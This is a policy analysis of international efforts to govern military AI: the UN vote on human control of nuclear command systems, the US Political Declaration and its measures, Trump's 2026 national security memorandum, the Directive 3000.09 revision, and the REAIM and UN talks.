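On 1 December 2025, two months before the A Coruña summit, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding. It demands that, until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated, states keep human control and oversight over the systems for commanding and communicating with nuclear forces, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming this.

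The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

The three states that made the 2022 commitment voted against a resolution based on much the same principle. According to RSIS, they said the text didn't reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command systems. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to take up the issue before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the resolution left out risks outside command systems and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage and disclose theirs.

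These explanations come from the governments themselves, so they are more useful than most of the evidence about REAIM. No government is reported to have argued that a machine should be free to decide on a nuclear strike. They disagreed about what else the text should contain and who should negotiate it. Governments that accept a principle in their own words may resist it when other states write the text and ask them to publish their policies. The same could be true of the REAIM documents, although the vote doesn't prove it.

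### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed human involvement in military AI again when they met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC the next day that they had agreed military AI decisions should involve humans. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of the trip and said that competition between the two countries over AI would not affect it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries Reuters' report of the interview.

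Bessent's descriptions of the agreement differ in scope. In one, he said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI.) This would cover even the choice of a single target. In another, he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That version would let a general order an offensive and leave autonomous drones to pick individual targets within it. He didn't define a major operation or say what the human would have to do.

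AsiaOne's report mentions "other safeguards" without listing any and contains no Chinese account of the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. Other states therefore have no agreed wording to endorse and no way to judge whether either side is complying.

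If Bessent's account is right, the understanding makes it less likely that either government declined the Pathways at A Coruña in February because it opposed human involvement as such. The Pathways asks that decision-support systems support human judgement and not replace it, and both governments accepted a broadly similar idea nine months later, by his account.

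## Have the commitments changed what governments do?

It is hard to show that endorsing these texts has changed how any armed force behaves. The United States and the United Kingdom, two endorsers with detailed rules on military AI, had adopted their main principles before the Political Declaration. The Declaration did lead governments to start talks on how to apply its measures. But the US government has since changed direction, and the newest diplomatic work is at the United Nations.

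### The first meeting of endorsing states

Steene and Jenks presented the Declaration as the "beginning of a process" that would lead to strong international norms, with regular talks among the endorsing states. Those talks began with the plenary near Washington in March 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 endorsing governments took part and 14 countries that had not endorsed the text observed.

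The delegates set up three working groups to study implementation for a year and gather feedback for a second plenary in 2025. Between them, the groups covered nine of the ten measures:

- The United States and Bahrain led a group on assurance, which covered well-defined uses, testing and safeguards against failure (measures H, I and J).
- Canada and Portugal led a group on accountability, which covered appropriate care, auditable documentation and training (E, F and G).
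- Austria led a group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias (B, C and D).

The remaining measure, A, asks armed forces to adopt the principles. The delegates grouped auditing with training and care rather than with the technical work on testing. This makes some sense, because records are of little use if an army's staff can't interpret them.

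Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The agenda drew heavily on American practice, including the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online set of materials to help officials apply ethical principles to projects. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, said afterwards that allied nations had given "incredibly positive feedback". He is not a neutral judge of his own work, but the toolkit shows how the Declaration could make a practical difference, since a defence ministry with few AI specialists could borrow a test procedure instead of inventing one.

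The endorsing governments hold these discussions in private. That probably helps officials be frank about their difficulties, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what governments choose to release. Breaking Defense and Akin Gump described the groups as they were starting, so their accounts can't show what the groups later produced or whether they still meet. By the time the second plenary was due, Donald Trump's administration had replaced the one that organised the first.

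### What governments have published

The endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures. The United States has published a good deal about its rules, including its ethical principles, the toolkit and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but far less about individual systems. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces can deploy them. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that officials had repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with these reviews.

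They were still "largely unforthcoming" almost three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The public can therefore read the rules for the reviews but can't find out which weapons have passed one. The Pentagon has good reason to hide what a particular weapon can do, but it could publish how many reviews it holds each year and how many weapons fail without revealing much.

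The United Kingdom has also published general policy. Its Ministry of Defence set out five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and issued a directive on applying them, JSP 936, in November 2024. One principle, "understanding", goes further than measure F because it covers a system's outputs as well as its design. The directive came out a year after Britain endorsed the Declaration and could reasonably count as information about implementation. However, the principles predate the Declaration, so the timing doesn't show that the Declaration prompted the directive.

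A better test would be whether countries that had no policy on military AI in 2023 wrote one after endorsing the Declaration. If several of the smaller endorsers had done so, using the ten measures as their template, that would be good evidence of an effect.

### US policy since 2025

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Joe Biden's national security policy on AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews of the directive. It also orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against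 these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The memorandum doesn't mention the Political Declaration, so it neither withdraws nor renews the US endorsement. This omission, the US vote against the 2025 UN resolution, and the US refusal to endorse the Pathways suggest that the administration isn't acting on the Declaration. It is unclear whether the administration still formally supports the text.

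Most of the ten measures have some counterpart in the memorandum:

| Measure in the November text | Closest provision in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| A: adopt the principles | No mention of the Declaration |
| B: lawful use, with steps such as legal reviews | Compliance with "applicable laws"; no mention of legal reviews or international law |
| C: oversight by senior officials | Commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties and privacy |
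| D: minimise unintended bias | No AI that embeds "ideological bias" |
| E: appropriate care | Use in line with law, policy and guidance |
| F: development auditable by defence staff | No direct counterpart |
| G: training, partly against automation bias | A curriculum on capabilities and limitations; no mention of automation bias |
| H: explicit, well-defined uses | Technologies "optimized for their intended use" |
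| I: testing over the whole life of a system | Rigorous testing, with standard methods due within 120 days |
| J: safeguards such as deactivation | Ability to monitor a system and take corrective action |

The two texts match most closely on testing and control. They match poorly on bias, because the memorandum's clause deals with ideological bias, such as a chatbot that favours one side in politics, while Measure D also covers technical faults, such as a vehicle detector that does badly in unfamiliar terrain. The memorandum's testing requirements might catch that fault, but its clause on bias would not.

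The memorandum's section on accountability is also narrower than its title suggests. It makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans. It doesn't mention foreign civilians, who are usually the people most at risk from a targeting error. Elsewhere, however, Trump says that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and the "applicable laws" include the humanitarian law that already binds the United States.

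The clause on vendors is compatible with measure J, because the armed forces would keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and only the company would lose it. If a firm learned that its targeting software failed in snow, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a fix, but it could not withdraw the software or make a major change to it without approval. The approval requirement should help auditors, since the government would know about any major change to the version in use. The clause would also stop a company from cutting off a use that it believed to be unlawful, which is an outside check that the Declaration never called for.

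None of Trump's orders clearly breaks any of the ten measures. But that is only mildly reassuring, because a government can satisfy most of the measures in many ways.

### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The update of the directive may matter more than the memorandum itself. For weapons, the directive is one of the main ways the United States puts the Declaration's measures into practice, including senior oversight (measure C) and auditable technology (measure F). Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon has revised it since, but *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle.

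Officials could use an annual review to add tests for new kinds of AI, or to loosen a requirement each year that is slowing a programme down. A week after Trump signed the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement.

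The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. There seem to be no public reports that the Pentagon has issued the update, though it could have done so without announcing it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so part of the new policy will stay secret.

This uncertainty makes it hard to judge between the administration and its critics. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the administration's policy will ensure responsible use and preserve clear lines of accountability. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the references to civil liberties as "lip service". The memorandum still requires testing and control, but how demanding those requirements are will depend largely on the new directive and on the testing methods that agencies write.

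Congress may set some of the rules itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the bill would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Declaration's drafters dropped in 2023. Weapons would have to record the data and logic they use to select targets, which goes beyond measure F. The Pentagon would also have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. This resembles the incident reporting in the Pathways, which the United States had declined to endorse four months earlier.

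The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the new rules were not an attempt to slow it down. The Republican majority accepted the rules as part of the bill. But the bill's prospects were uncertain that summer, and the Arms Control Association describes the House version as sparer. The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that these systems work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough staff for the rigorous testing described in measure I.

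The Pentagon is reorganising to field large numbers of autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to choose the command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and to have it partly running by 1 October. The memo describes the command's mission in terms of speed, scale and cost. A single headquarters could make it clearer which senior officer is responsible for a system, as measure C intends, but it will also put that officer under pressure to deliver quickly.

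### The dispute over a treaty

Stop Killer Robots and other supporters of a treaty think texts like the Declaration are too vague to constrain anyone. Defenders reply that one text needs flexible wording to cover everything from missiles to payroll software. That is a fair point about the drafting, but recent American policy supports the critics. The United States replaced its national policy on military AI and began revising its directive, and it never had to explain how either step fitted the Declaration's measures, which it had written.

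Critics also point out that nobody can enforce a political text. Its defenders can answer that enforcement of weapons treaties is often weak too, and that governments can start applying a political text at once. The 2024 plenary took place only 13 months after the first version of the Declaration, whereas experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without producing a treaty. Still, even an unenforced treaty is harder to abandon than a political text, which a state can just ignore, because leaving a treaty usually requires formal notice that other governments and the state's own legislature can challenge.

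The most serious accusation is that the United States promoted the Declaration to head off a treaty. Successive US administrations have opposed a binding agreement, and the Declaration gave them an alternative to offer. But the Geneva talks had slowed well before 2023. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, attributes the weak result of that November's talks to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and Russia was not among the Declaration's endorsers in November 2023. Both governments would probably have resisted a treaty without the Declaration.

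Endorsing the Declaration doesn't seem to stop a government from wanting a treaty. Austria led the Declaration's working group on oversight and is also one of the most active supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two projects overlap only in part, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out software that recommends targets to a human officer, which the Declaration covers.

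Defenders also claim that a voluntary text can win broad support quickly and become firmer over time. In March 2024, Depp called the Declaration "a blueprint for a growing consensus" and pointed to the range of countries that had joined, from Japan to Libya. Support did grow quickly in 2023, but the claim that it is broad is weaker. The Declaration had 58 endorsers at the end of 2024, while Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports almost three times as many states backing a UN resolution. That vote overstates support for a treaty, though, because voting for a resolution commits a government to very little, and by the group's own count only about 70 states were ready to negotiate in Geneva.

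The Declaration itself has shown little sign so far of becoming firmer. Its drafters loosened much of the wording in 2023, and the United States, its main sponsor, then lost interest. Some of its ideas have developed elsewhere, such as the audit trails in the Pathways and the targeting records in the Senate bill. These examples somewhat support the defenders' view, but neither is binding yet.

### What happened to the Global Commission's proposals

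REAIM's Global Commission made five core recommendations in its September 2025 report to try to move the process towards firmer commitments. Five months later, according to RSIS, the Pathways took up two of them: to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

They left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help states build their knowledge. RSIS suggests that governments were wary of paying for new international bodies.

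A government can carry out the two accepted recommendations at home, at its own pace, and many had already agreed to something similar. The other three would have required states to make binding commitments to one another or to fund something together. It is therefore hard to credit the commission with much influence on the Pathways, at least through its core recommendations.

The network of experts may be the greatest loss for smaller countries. An army that buys a targeting system from abroad needs people who can read the test records, and many states have few such people. A shared pool of experts would have helped them carry out the audits that measure F is meant to make possible.

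### The move to the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where they sponsored two resolutions. In Resolution 79/239, in 2024, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI from states, companies and others. In Resolution 80/58, in 2025, it called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States voted for the first and against the second, and Russia opposed both.

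Those talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Campaign groups could take part as well as governments, and Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) sets out the group's recommendations to the talks. The UN talks have an advantage over REAIM because every member state can attend, including Russia, but they are less focused on practical measures than the Declaration's working groups were meant to be.

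On 30 October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution that provides for structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) notes that states have not yet agreed, at the UN or in REAIM, on what outcome they want, and are due to discuss this at the dialogues. They could choose a treaty, another voluntary text or more talks. The dialogues will give states some of what the Global Commission wanted from a permanent forum, but only for two years.

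Companies are likely to have a say in these discussions because they build much of the technology. SIPRI warns that firms could gain undue influence over the rules even if governments formally make every decision. The risk is greatest where officials lack the expertise to tell neutral technical advice from advice that serves a company's commercial interest. For example, a ministry that needs the manufacturer's help to audit a system will struggle to judge the manufacturer's advice on what the audit should cover.

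REAIM's future is less clear. The A Coruña summit ended in February 2026 with no indication of another in 2027. RSIS argued later that month that a fourth summit would need a committed host, probably a middle power, and might do better to work on putting safeguards into practice than to negotiate another document.
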